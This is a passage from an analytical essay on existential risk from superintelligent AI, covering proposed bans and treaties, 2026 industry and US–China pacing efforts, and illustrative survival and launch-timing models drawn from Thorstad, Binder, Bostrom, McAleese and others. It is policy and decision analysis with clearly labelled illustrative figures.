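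Governments can dismantle nuclear weapons, as South Africa did around 1990, but the knowledge of how to build them remains. Nielsen (2026) notes in *Which Future?* that amateurs have drawn up plausible bomb designs and that the bottleneck is fissile material, which the nuclear powers control fairly well. Disarmament would give the world months or years of warning of a nuclear attack instead of minutes. This would greatly reduce the risk, but only as long as countries choose not to rearm.

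Biology has no such bottleneck. Nielsen argues that a deep understanding of how viruses work is useful for both medicine and weapons, and that developers can't build lasting safeguards into design tools that others can retrain. He prefers to make the surroundings safer, as people do with fire. Matches can still start fires, but the United States was spending over $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014.

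### Is self-improving AI inevitable?

The computer scientist Jeff Clune co-founded a company called Recursive Superintelligence to work on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says he believes humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI, so the best he can do is help make it safe. He adds that self-improvement could help with safety, because automated methods already find failures in AI models and can help developers patch them.

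In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they expect a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. They want an international treaty to stop its development and put the chips it requires under supervision.

Clune says he believes the technology is inevitable but gives no argument for it. His best argument would be that a company that stops will lose its place to a competitor that doesn't. But this shows only that no company can avoid the risk alone, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty between states. The belief is also partly self-fulfilling, since every talented researcher who joins the work because of it brings the technology closer. Clune has a commercial interest in the belief too, although that doesn't make him wrong.

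Nielsen rejects the general view that technologies arrive whatever people do. He argues that there are so many possible technologies that almost all of them will never exist, and that ideas and institutions affect which ones do. This is a good reply to the claim that everything possible gets built, but it is weaker against a specific technology that several rich companies are already trying to build. Yet even the chief AI officer of Meta, one of those companies, urged the industry in November 2026 to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In the same post, he wrote that superintelligence "is arriving".

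Whether to try for a ban depends on its chance of holding and on what happens if it fails. Suppose, for illustration, that self-improving AI carries a 6% existential risk if careful developers build it, and 20% if a failed ban leaves the field to careless ones. Leaving aside what the world would lose without the technology, the ban is better only if its chance of holding is above 70%. If safety research continued during the ban and kept the risk after a failed ban at 6%, any chance of success would make the ban better. Supporters and opponents of a ban should therefore be able to agree that it shouldn't stop research on controlling the technology.

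A treaty also has to last. With a hypothetical 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about an even chance of surviving 34 years. People would still know how to build the technology, as they would after nuclear disarmament, so a ban would replace one dangerous transition with a smaller danger that persists for as long as the technology is within reach.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

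Only some of the proposals made in 2026 would avoid the risk. In September, US lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Maura Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). On the same day, Miotti urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

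The industry's proposals would reduce the risk by slowing development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in June for legal powers to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By 30 November he wanted the US government to be able to halt development temporarily. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he also asked Congress to stop developers from using their latest models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days. As an illustration, that would limit self-improvement to at most four to six generations a year, which is still fast.

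On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that OpenAI would let the limits rise as safeguards improve, and would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. OpenAI suggests setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. This is a useful start because any limit needs something that inspectors can measure. But perplexity depends on which text the testers choose and doesn't directly measure whether a model can do harm.

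The companies' actions are better evidence than their essays of whether they can slow down. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Anthropic is delaying the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks, which Amodei considers substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These decisions show that companies can slow down despite competition, but not that they would stop for years. OpenAI complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* lists the heads of Nvidia and Meta among those who want to press ahead.

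### The US–China talks

A ban would fail without both the United States and China, so their talks are the best test of whether a treaty is feasible. In September the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

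Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control at all times. Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. A day later, Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) puts their next meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

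The military agreement, as Bessent describes it, restricts how armies use AI but not how capable it becomes. He gave no details of how either side would check compliance. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, and point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. They also note that any treaty would be harder to verify because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

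Governments could limit advanced AI by controlling advanced chips, much as they limit bombs by controlling fissile material. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to some of these chips, so governments can evidently control who uses them. But the United States is using that control to stay ahead, and China is responding by developing its own chips. A treaty would require both countries to open their data centres to inspection. Rendall and colleagues still see a chance for a treaty, because China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

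As of the end of November 2026, a ban is possible, but no government with a leading AI industry has adopted one as policy. An assessor should classify AI as a risk that people can reduce now and might avoid later, and estimate the probability of a lasting ban separately. Agreed limits on training, enforced by inspectors, would justify raising that estimate, but another promise to keep humans in control would barely change it.

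### How much residual risk humanity can survive

Whether reducing a risk is enough depends on how the remaining hazard changes over time. Any constant hazard, however small, makes disaster certain eventually. For example, a hypothetical constant hazard of 0.1% a year leaves a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years. Halving the hazard raises that chance to 61%, but the chance of surviving 2,000 years is still only 37%.

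The result is completely different if the hazard keeps falling. Suppose it starts at h₀ and drops by a fraction d each year. The yearly hazards then add up to h₀/d, even over an unlimited future, so the chance of surviving for all time is approximately

S = e^(−h₀/d)

If the hazard is 0.1% in the first year and falls by 5% each year, the yearly hazards add up to 0.02 and the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. The table is also an illustration, and every case in it starts at 0.1% a year.

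| How the hazard changes | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% a year | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| Falls by 1% a year without end | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| Falls by 5% a year without end | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Falls by 5% a year to 0.001%, then stops | 98% | 97% | 36% |

The last two rows look almost identical for a thousand years. A century of falling risk is therefore weak evidence that humanity is permanently safe, because the small hazard that remains may never go away. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the yearly hazards add up to a finite total.

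Whether AI risk can be avoided or only reduced depends on whether the danger occurs once or recurs. As an illustration, a 10% risk from a single transition, followed by the 98% case, leaves an 88% chance of surviving for all time. If each new generation of AI instead brought a fresh 1% risk, the chance of surviving a hundred generations would be 37%. Safety methods would then have to lower the risk with every generation, because a method that only kept it constant would eventually fail.

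### Does lasting danger make reduction less valuable?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think existential risk is high should value reducing it less than they usually do. Harris summarizes the argument. In the simplest model, every century has the same value, v, and the same risk, r. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this and all later centuries is v/r. An effort that removes a fraction f of this century's risk therefore gains

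f × r × (v/r) = f × v

If every century has the same risk and the same value, the benefit of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how large the risk is. For example, halving a 20% risk removes ten percentage points of risk to a future expected to last five centuries, and halving a 2% risk removes one point of risk to a future expected to last fifty. Both gain half a century's worth of value. Removing this century's risk completely would gain no more than one century's worth.

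The algebra is right, but the conclusion is easy to overstate. Half a century of life for billions of people is worth a great deal. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may deserve a place among several priorities, but denies that it is overwhelmingly more important than everything else. His argument also doesn't change how the hazards rank against each other.

Thorstad's conclusion depends on the risk staying high. If, for example, the risk is 20% this century but 0.1% in every later one, the future after this century is worth about 1,000 centuries. Halving the present risk then gains 100 centuries, instead of the half century it would gain if the risk stayed at 20%. Thorstad calls the belief in such a short dangerous period the time of perils hypothesis. He examines three reasons for it and finds none convincing: that humanity will grow wiser, that richer societies will spend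 more on safety, and that people will settle other planets. Other planets, for instance, would offer little protection from misaligned AI.

One commenter on the summary objects that Thorstad discusses AGI only in a footnote, although the main reason people believe in a time of perils is that a well-behaved superintelligence could permanently lower every other risk. Another commenter calls that hope "severely unproven". The omission leaves a large gap in Thorstad's case, but anyone who fills it has to explain why superintelligence would lower the risk and keep it low. Thorstad's formula shows that an assessor is mistaken to claim both that risk will stay high and that reducing it has astronomical value.

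### Can safety work make a later failure worse?

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present an argument against reducing the risk in the usual way. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so if she were given it, she would die instead of breaking an ankle.

They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises. The first is that a safety failure, meaning an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, will certainly happen. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be. The third is that safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. The fourth is that people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

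An optimist would deny the first premise and say that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety, unlike destruction, requires precision. They add that even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance, and each lapse would do more harm as AI became more powerful. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will be perfect forever, but they don't show that failure is certain.

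The argument is weakest in its focus on the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues themselves give a counterexample in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it means that the first successful attack is a larger one, but it plainly does more good than harm. They answer that the case of AI is less clear, because an early disaster might prevent a later one.

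Whether a safety measure saves lives can depend on how likely an early failure is to end dangerous AI. Suppose an early failure would kill 100,000 people and a later one 10 million, and a safety measure would prevent the early failure. If the early failure would certainly end dangerous AI, the measure saves lives only if it leaves less than a 1% chance of the later failure. If the early failure had only a 20% chance of ending dangerous AI, and the later failure were otherwise certain, the measure would save lives as long as it left less than an 81% chance of the later failure. The security incidents of 2026 killed nobody and led to pauses of weeks, so a real disaster might stop development for much longer. But relying on a deadly disaster to prompt a pause is poor policy when better regulation could achieve the same pause.

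The argument does identify a real danger in one kind of safety work. Some measures mainly let companies deploy more powerful systems, as chalk lets a climber go higher. Others also limit the harm if something goes wrong, like handles fixed to the rock that help a climber go up but also let her slow a fall. For each measure, an assessor should ask how developers would respond to it. If they would use all the added safety to move faster, the measure doesn't reduce the risk. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that their argument might support bans on some research or restrictions on hardware, which would bring them closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than to people who want no safety measures at all.

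### Does natural risk justify taking new risks?

People sometimes defend a new risk by pointing out that nature already imposes larger ones. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, calls this the argument of dominant risk. He was writing about a particle collider that some feared might produce a form of matter able to consume the Earth. Under one version, the "asteroid test", an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from large asteroids, which he put at about 1 in a billion a year.

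Kent replies that a risk people can't avoid doesn't entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one on others. Everyone alive will probably die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself on the grounds that far more people die naturally. He adds that asteroids are not an example of an unavoidable risk, since people could develop defences against them. He concedes that many thoughtful people accept some version of the test.

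AI would fail the test, so the dispute over it hardly matters here. As an illustration, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 works out to about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is nearly 50,000 times the limit and about 40 times the tightest survival bound on all natural risk combined. Anyone who wants to justify building self-improving AI has to rely on its benefits or its power to remove other risks, because the risk from asteroids is too small to justify it.

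Kent's other test is to convert a small chance of extinction into expected deaths. One group of physicists considered the collider safe because the chance of disaster was below 1 in 50 million. With 6 billion people alive, a risk at that limit means 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubts that anyone would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. As an illustration, the same calculation for AI, with 8 billion people and the superforecasters' figure, gives about 30 million expected deaths. Expected deaths leave out the benefits, as Kent admits, but they make it harder to dismiss a fraction of a percent as negligible.

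Those who accept a residual risk also have to decide how much is too much. Arthur Compton, a leader of the atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have cancelled the first test if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made the figure up. Kent wants societies to agree on such limits in advance, with advice from experts who have no stake in the project. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who have a very large stake in AI development, made some of the most detailed proposals of 2026.

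## Working out whether AI removes more risk than it adds

Supporters of superintelligence often argue that it would protect humanity, for example by detecting a new pathogen early or by helping rival states avoid a war. To judge that argument, an assessor needs the net risk, meaning the existential risk that AI adds minus the existential risk that it removes. The account has three entries:

- **Transition risk** is the chance that launching the first superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe.
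- **Added background risk** is the extra danger of war, cyberattack and disease that AI creates before any superintelligence exists.
- **Removed background risk** is the danger from all other sources that a safe superintelligence would end.

Humanity has to survive the years before the launch, the launch itself and the years after it, so the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances for each stage, not a sum of the entries. Suppose, for illustration, that hazards other than AI carry a steady risk of 8% a century, and that developers launch a superintelligence in ten years with a 10% transition risk. AI doubles the background hazard until then, and a safe system cuts it to a tenth of its original level afterwards. The chance of surviving the century is then 0.983 × 0.9 × 0.993, or about 88%.

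| Illustration | Next 100 years | Next 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk without AI | 8% | 34% |
| Existential risk with AI | 12% | 15% |
| Net risk | +4 points | −19 points |
| Transition risk at which AI breaks even | 5.7% | 30% |

On the same estimates, AI raises total risk over one century but lowers it over five. People who disagree about whether AI raises or lowers total risk may therefore only be considering different periods. The figures in the right-hand column also depend on the strong assumption that nobody will find another way to make the world safer within 500 years.

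### AI as a cause and a cure of other risks

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a common national security formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. AI may raise all three factors at once: attackers can do more, complicated systems have more hidden weaknesses, and people have less time to respond. Because the factors are multiplied, modest increases in each can produce a much larger increase in risk. As a hypothetical example, if each factor rose by 20%, the risk would rise by 73%.

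Defenders can use the same tools to lower each factor. The federation's briefing for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, recommends speeding up defensive uses in cybersecurity and biosecurity while restricting access to the most dangerous capabilities. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* describes how an AI arms race could hinder international cooperation and draw resources away from other dangers. It also calls AI a potentially powerful tool against existential risks, but does not estimate the net effect.

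An assessor can try to compare the risk AI removes with the risk it adds one hazard at a time. In the earlier example of a nuclear launch caused by a false alarm, the risk was about 0.035% a year. Suppose AI helps officers halve the number of alarms still unresolved at the deadline, but an arms race doubles the time the world spends in crisis. In this illustration, the risk becomes 0.03% a year. The two effects nearly cancel, so counting only one would give a badly wrong total.

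Biology is the one area where researchers have estimated how much AI could increase the risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* separately models epidemics started by a lone attacker. In that model, the yearly risk might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled noticeably more people to make a dangerous pathogen.

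Neither figure can be used directly in this comparison. As an illustration, a global catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would kill 8,000 times as many people as the epidemic in the forecast. The fivefold increase applies to existential risk only if AI helps the most destructive attacks as much as smaller ones. Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 a century for engineered pandemics is about 0.03% a year. If AI did help both equally, then, for illustration, multiplying that rate by five for a decade would add about 1.3 percentage points of existential risk, which is as much as many forecasters' whole estimate for AI.

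How the risks AI adds and removes compare depends on what kind of technology it turns out to be. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes three views. If AI is mostly hype, it adds and removes little risk. If it is a powerful but normal technology that spreads through institutions, most of its effect is added background risk. Transition risk and removed background risk are the largest effects only if AI leads to autonomous systems far more capable than people.

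### When would a launch give the best chance of survival?

The example fixed the launch at ten years, but developers and governments have some choice about the date. A later launch gives researchers more time to make the system safe, and it also leaves humanity exposed to everything else for longer. Let b be the background hazard per year and a(T) the transition risk if the launch happens after T years. Safety work lowers that risk at a rate g, so a(T) = a(0) × e^(−gT). If success ends all other existential risk, the chance of surviving is

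S(T) = e^(−bT) × (1 − a(T))

Waiting one more year costs about b × (1 − a), the chance that another disaster strikes when the launch would have succeeded. It gains about g × a, the fall in transition risk. Waiting pays until the two are equal, which happens when a has fallen to

a* = b / (b + g)

If the transition risk is already below that level, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. In the table's example, the transition risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year.

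| What counts as background risk | Hazard per year | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural risk alone | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 92 years |
| Superforecasters' extinction risk from everything except AI | 0.008% | 0.08% | 48 years |
| A round figure, close to Ord's total for other risks | 0.1% | 1% | 23 years |
| A very dangerous world | 1% | 9% | 1 year |

The comparison of hazards affects how safe AI should be before it is launched. Someone who weighs AI against only asteroids and volcanoes should demand a launch a thousand times safer than someone who roughly shares Ord's estimates of the danger from engineered pandemics and unknown technologies. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting 23 years to launch gives a 97% chance of survival, compared with 90% for launching now or waiting a century.

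The best wait also depends on the pace of safety work, and is longest when that pace is moderate. When progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, a short wait is enough. As an illustration, at the same 0.1% hazard, the best wait is about 10 years if transition risk falls by 1% a year, 38 years at 3%, 23 years at 10% and 8 years at 50%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) finds the same pattern in a model that counts years of life for people alive today.

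### Binder's model and a straight-line alternative

Binder published essentially this model in 2021. Bostrom summarizes its result as saying that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. In Binder's version, anyone who tries to build a superintelligence succeeds. A misaligned one kills everyone, while an aligned one lets humanity reach its full potential. Only the chance of the good outcome matters. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and transition risk falling by 10% a year, Binder reaches the 1% threshold in the table.

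In the model, if the background hazard never falls below some fixed level, humanity will eventually die out without superintelligence. Launching at some point is therefore better than never launching, however dangerous the system is. This conclusion follows from the assumption about the hazard rather than from anything about AI.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese instead guesses that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have carried a 50% existential risk. He chose a number between Ord's 10%, which assumes serious work on safety, and the 90% or more he would expect without it. He also assumes the risk falls by one percentage point a year, so researchers would need about 50 years to bring it close to zero.

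He compares this with the state risks from natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, which total about 0.003% a year on Ord's figures. A year of delay therefore removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. McAleese concludes that if these were the only other dangers, people could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without building up much risk. Over that period, the risk would add up to about 3% (illustration), which is small compared with 50% but large compared with the thresholds in the table.

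He would speed up development only if the other risks exceeded about 1% a year. The survival formula gives a higher threshold at the start. For illustration, if the launch carries a 50% risk, half of the worlds that avoid another disaster by launching early are lost in the launch, so the other risks would have to exceed 2% a year. The threshold falls to 1% as the launch becomes safe.

The best wait and the chance of survival both depend on the shape of the decline in AI risk. If a 50% risk falls in a straight line by one percentage point a year, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the best wait is 50 years and the chance of survival is 95%. If each year instead removes 2% of the remaining risk, the best wait is 118 years and the chance of survival is 85% (illustration). Researchers could not tell the two curves apart after the first year, because one percentage point off a 50% risk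 is also a 2% proportional cut. McAleese calls the straight line a guess and says diminishing returns might slow progress.

McAleese's strongest argument for haste concerns other dangerous technologies. On Ord's figures, engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies carry a combined risk of about 8% this century, close to the 10% for AI. If safe superintelligence came first, it could help people survive these other risks. As an illustration, if it removed them entirely, the chance of survival would rise from 83% to 90%. But putting AI first leaves less time to make it safe, and would lower the chance of survival if the rush raised AI's risk above about 17%. McAleese prefers to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, which would change the order without shortening the time for safety work. He admits that this would take a great deal of coordination.

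### The great downside dilemma

Civilization faced choices like this before AI. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) describes them as risks that will greatly improve the human condition if they work out, but may destroy civilization if they do not. Baum's examples include the first atomic bomb test, which some physicists feared might ignite the atmosphere, and radio messages to possible aliens. The Arecibo message of 1974 went toward stars 25,000 light years away, so we won't know the outcome for about 50,000 years.

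Whether it is reasonable to launch a dangerous AI depends on the risk humanity faces without it. Baum asks whether people should launch an AI with a 50% chance of killing everyone if humanity otherwise has a 60% chance of dying out from something else. If only survival matters and there will be no later chance to launch, they should, because launching raises humanity's chance of survival from 40% to 50%.

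But building advanced AI later is usually an option too. Suppose that the 60% is spread evenly over a century and that safety work lowers the AI risk by 10% a year. Waiting 18 years then raises the chance of survival to 78%. A gamble that looks forced can be a poor choice when delay is possible, so an assessor should ask why someone presenting the dilemma has left delay out.

Baum also concludes that reducing poverty, war and environmental damage would make a dangerous launch less tempting, because people in desperate circumstances take greater risks. In the timing model, this means lowering b, the background hazard. For illustration, cutting b from 0.1% to 0.05% a year would halve the transition risk worth accepting, from 1% to 0.5%, and lengthen the best wait from 23 to 30 years.

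### Does delay buy safety?

The model assumes that safety improves steadily with time, but Bostrom thinks progress is more likely to come in bursts. Until AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and can only guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study the real system and use its abilities in their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, a moderate pace for several years, and very slow progress after that.

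If he is right, a year of delay just before launch is worth far more than a year of delay now. He also finds that it can be best to hurry towards AGI and then pause, but that conclusion relies on counting the people now alive who would die while the world waits. Preventing those deaths belongs with the other benefits of AI. If only humanity's survival counts, hurrying is hard to justify. For example, with a transition risk of 10% and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting is worthwhile even if early safety work cuts the transition risk by just 1% a year.

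Delaying a launch can also give the developer information about the risk. Bostrom models a developer who initially considers risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely, and whose tests fail with a probability equal to the true risk. In this illustration, the average estimated risk starts at 50%, then falls to about 20% if the system passes one test or rises to about 80% if it fails. A developer who lets the results decide the launch date does better than one who fixes the date in advance.

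The tests in his model can separate terrible systems from tolerable ones, but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Under the timing model, developers should launch only when the risk is around 1% or less. For illustration, a system with a 10% risk would pass ten such tests in a row about a third of the time. Developers would need much more sensitive tests, or some other argument for safety, to know that the threshold had been reached.

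### Races and stockpiled computing power

A pause lowers transition risk only if whoever launches advanced AI afterwards is at least nearly as careful as whoever would have launched it before. Bostrom notes that work might instead move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states, or continue in secret, and that an exemption for national security might shift it from companies to armies.

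A pause in AI training could also lead to a sudden leap when it ends if chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, and the world would have had no practice with intermediate systems. McAleese adds that cheaper hardware would allow more organizations to build a superintelligence, including small ones that have no safety staff and that inspectors might never notice. He suggests slowing hardware progress as well, so that the first developers able to build one are few and visible.

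An assessor can calculate how bad these effects would have to be for a pause to backfire. For example, suppose the transition risk is 10% and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. A five-year pause with 10% yearly safety progress cuts the transition risk to 6.1%, but the pause backfires if racing and spare hardware multiply that remaining risk by more than about 1.6. That multiplier is not extreme, so a badly designed pause could easily do harm. Any agreement should therefore cover hardware and foreign competitors, but the risk of backfiring does not justify rejecting every pause.

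Rivalry can also lead a government to launch at a higher risk than is best for humanity, because it cares about its own survival as well as humanity's and may fear destruction by an enemy far more than human extinction. If it puts the danger of such destruction at 1% a year, then under the formula it should launch at a 9% risk, whereas launching at 1% would be best for humanity (illustration). Binder points out that a published safety technique that cuts the risk from 12% to 8% could therefore cause such a government to launch when it would otherwise have waited. Safety research still helps, but its effect on total risk depends on who is ready to act on it.

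### Would safe AI end the other risks?

McAleese treats it almost as a matter of definition that an aligned superintelligence would remove more risk than it adds, because it would not be a danger itself and would be powerful enough to remove every other danger. But power is not enough, since a system that obeys its owners might be able to prevent a war and still not do so if they want to fight it. It could design an asteroid defence or a vaccine, but protection against secret weapons programmes might require surveillance that people would refuse or that could become a permanent tyranny.

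The timing model can handle partial protection. Suppose success removes a share k of the background hazard, and the aim is the longest expected future. The threshold then becomes

a* = k × b / (b + g)

As an illustration, with the 0.1% hazard and 10% safety progress, if AI removes only half of the background risk, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.5% and the wait lengthens to 30 years. If it removes only a tenth, the threshold falls to 0.1% and the wait lengthens to 46 years.

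If k is zero or negative, no launch date improves humanity's chances of survival, and only other benefits could justify the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines such a case, in which AI does nothing to reduce existential risk and the faster growth it brings raises the yearly hazard, in one version towards a fixed ceiling. This would describe a world in which well-behaved AI systems keep inventing things that people misuse.

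Estimating k requires going through the hazards one at a time. On Ord's figures, engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies make up about 96% of the background risk, and natural disasters about 0.1% (illustration). An AI that protected humanity perfectly from asteroids and volcanoes would therefore barely reduce that risk. The case for AI reducing it substantially depends almost entirely on whether AI would control dangerous technologies that mostly don't exist yet, some of which it might help to create.

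Using AI for protection can also make people dependent on it. If AI systems ran the world's defences against disease and cyberattack, a failure could leave people worse off than if they had kept running those defences themselves. Baum describes a similar problem with plans to cool the planet by injecting particles into the stratosphere. The particles last only about five to ten years, so if a war or pandemic stopped the injections, temperatures would rise rapidly when people were least able to cope.

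### What if background risk changes?

A constant background hazard is convenient to assume but unlikely. In the earlier example, the hazard started at 0.1% and fell by 5% a year, which gave a 98% chance of surviving forever. Binder's conclusion that launching eventually beats never launching still holds in that case, but launching at the best time, after 46 years, raises the chance of survival by only about 0.1 percentage points (illustration).

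Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that stagnation isn't safe once any dangerous technology exists. Growth can lower risk by producing technical solutions sooner and by making societies rich enough to pay for more safety. It can also shorten the time spent at a dangerous stage. If a stage carried a 0.5% risk each year, the total risk would be 18% over 40 years and 9.5% over 20.

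This reasoning suits state risks but not transition risks, which haste may increase. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner limited the claim to acceleration that affects all sectors equally. They also said acceleration could raise total risk if policy failed badly enough or if acceleration directly added to the danger. A race to superintelligence concentrates on one sector and may meet both conditions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* puts the chance that faster science reduces existential risk at about 50%, which gives little support to either side.

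The background hazard could also rise shortly before superintelligence arrives. Bostrom considers this more likely than a fall, because nearly general AI could spread the ability to make biological weapons or raise the stakes enough to start a major war. For illustration, if the hazard rose from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, the launch recommended under the model would come after 7 years at a 4.8% risk, instead of after 23 years at 1%. Transition risk might rise at the same time, since McAleese notes that a war between great powers would destroy the cooperation that safety depends on. The model doesn't account for this because it treats the two risks as independent.

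The result is also perverse, because the case for launching the next AI system early grows stronger as developers' present systems make the world more dangerous. Before accepting that case, an assessor should check whether people could lower the added background risk directly by restricting the systems that cause it. If they could, the added risk is no reason to hurry, and b in the formula should include only the hazard that would remain after those restrictions.

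## Weighing the benefits against the risk

Net risk leaves out most of what people hope to gain from superintelligence. Longer lives, better health and greater wealth matter even if they don't change humanity's chance of survival, so they belong in the net benefit. How much they change the answer depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now count, while on an impersonal view those of possible future people count too.

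Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so people alive now have no safe alternative.

### Launch now or never

His first model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. He gives the average person 40 more years without it, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age a little over 30. He assumes that a safe superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

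(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If safe AI added only 20 years, the right comparison would be 60 years with 40, and the break-even risk would fall to 33%.

The general formula also allows for better lives. With a yearly death rate of m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, and a quality of life of q₀ before and q₁ after, launching pays when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

| Life expectancy after a safe launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
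|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |

Quality matters a great deal if AI adds only 20 years, but hardly at all if it adds more than a thousand. The 97% figure applies only to someone who must launch now or never, so it is easy to misuse. The option of waiting changes the answer, as it does in Baum's downside dilemma.

### How long to wait

In the second model, safety work lowers the AI risk at a steady rate r. Waiting pays until the risk has fallen to

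a* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

This has almost the same form as the threshold in the survival model, b / (b + g), but deaths from all causes replace the background hazard. A life expectancy of 40 years means that 2.5% of people die each year. As an illustration, if AI risk falls by 10% a year, a launch is justified on the person-affecting view once that risk is below about 19%.

The table gives some of Bostrom's results. The columns show the AI risk today.

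| Yearly fall in AI risk | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

The 31 years in the first row is a correction. The published table repeats the 14 years from the cell beside it, which does not fit his formula.

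In the same row, launching at a 50% risk is the best choice under the model. A year's delay would cut that risk by only half a percentage point, and 2.5% of the people who might have benefited would die during that year.

The model overstates the harm of waiting because it assumes that people die at the same rate every year. Its 2.5% rate implies 200 million deaths in the first year among 8 billion people, but 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. Most people alive today will die decades from now. As an illustration, putting 0.8% into the formula lowers the threshold from 19% to about 6%. Someone who starts from a 10% risk would then wait a few years instead of launching at once. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the threshold would slowly rise too.

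### Discounting and better lives

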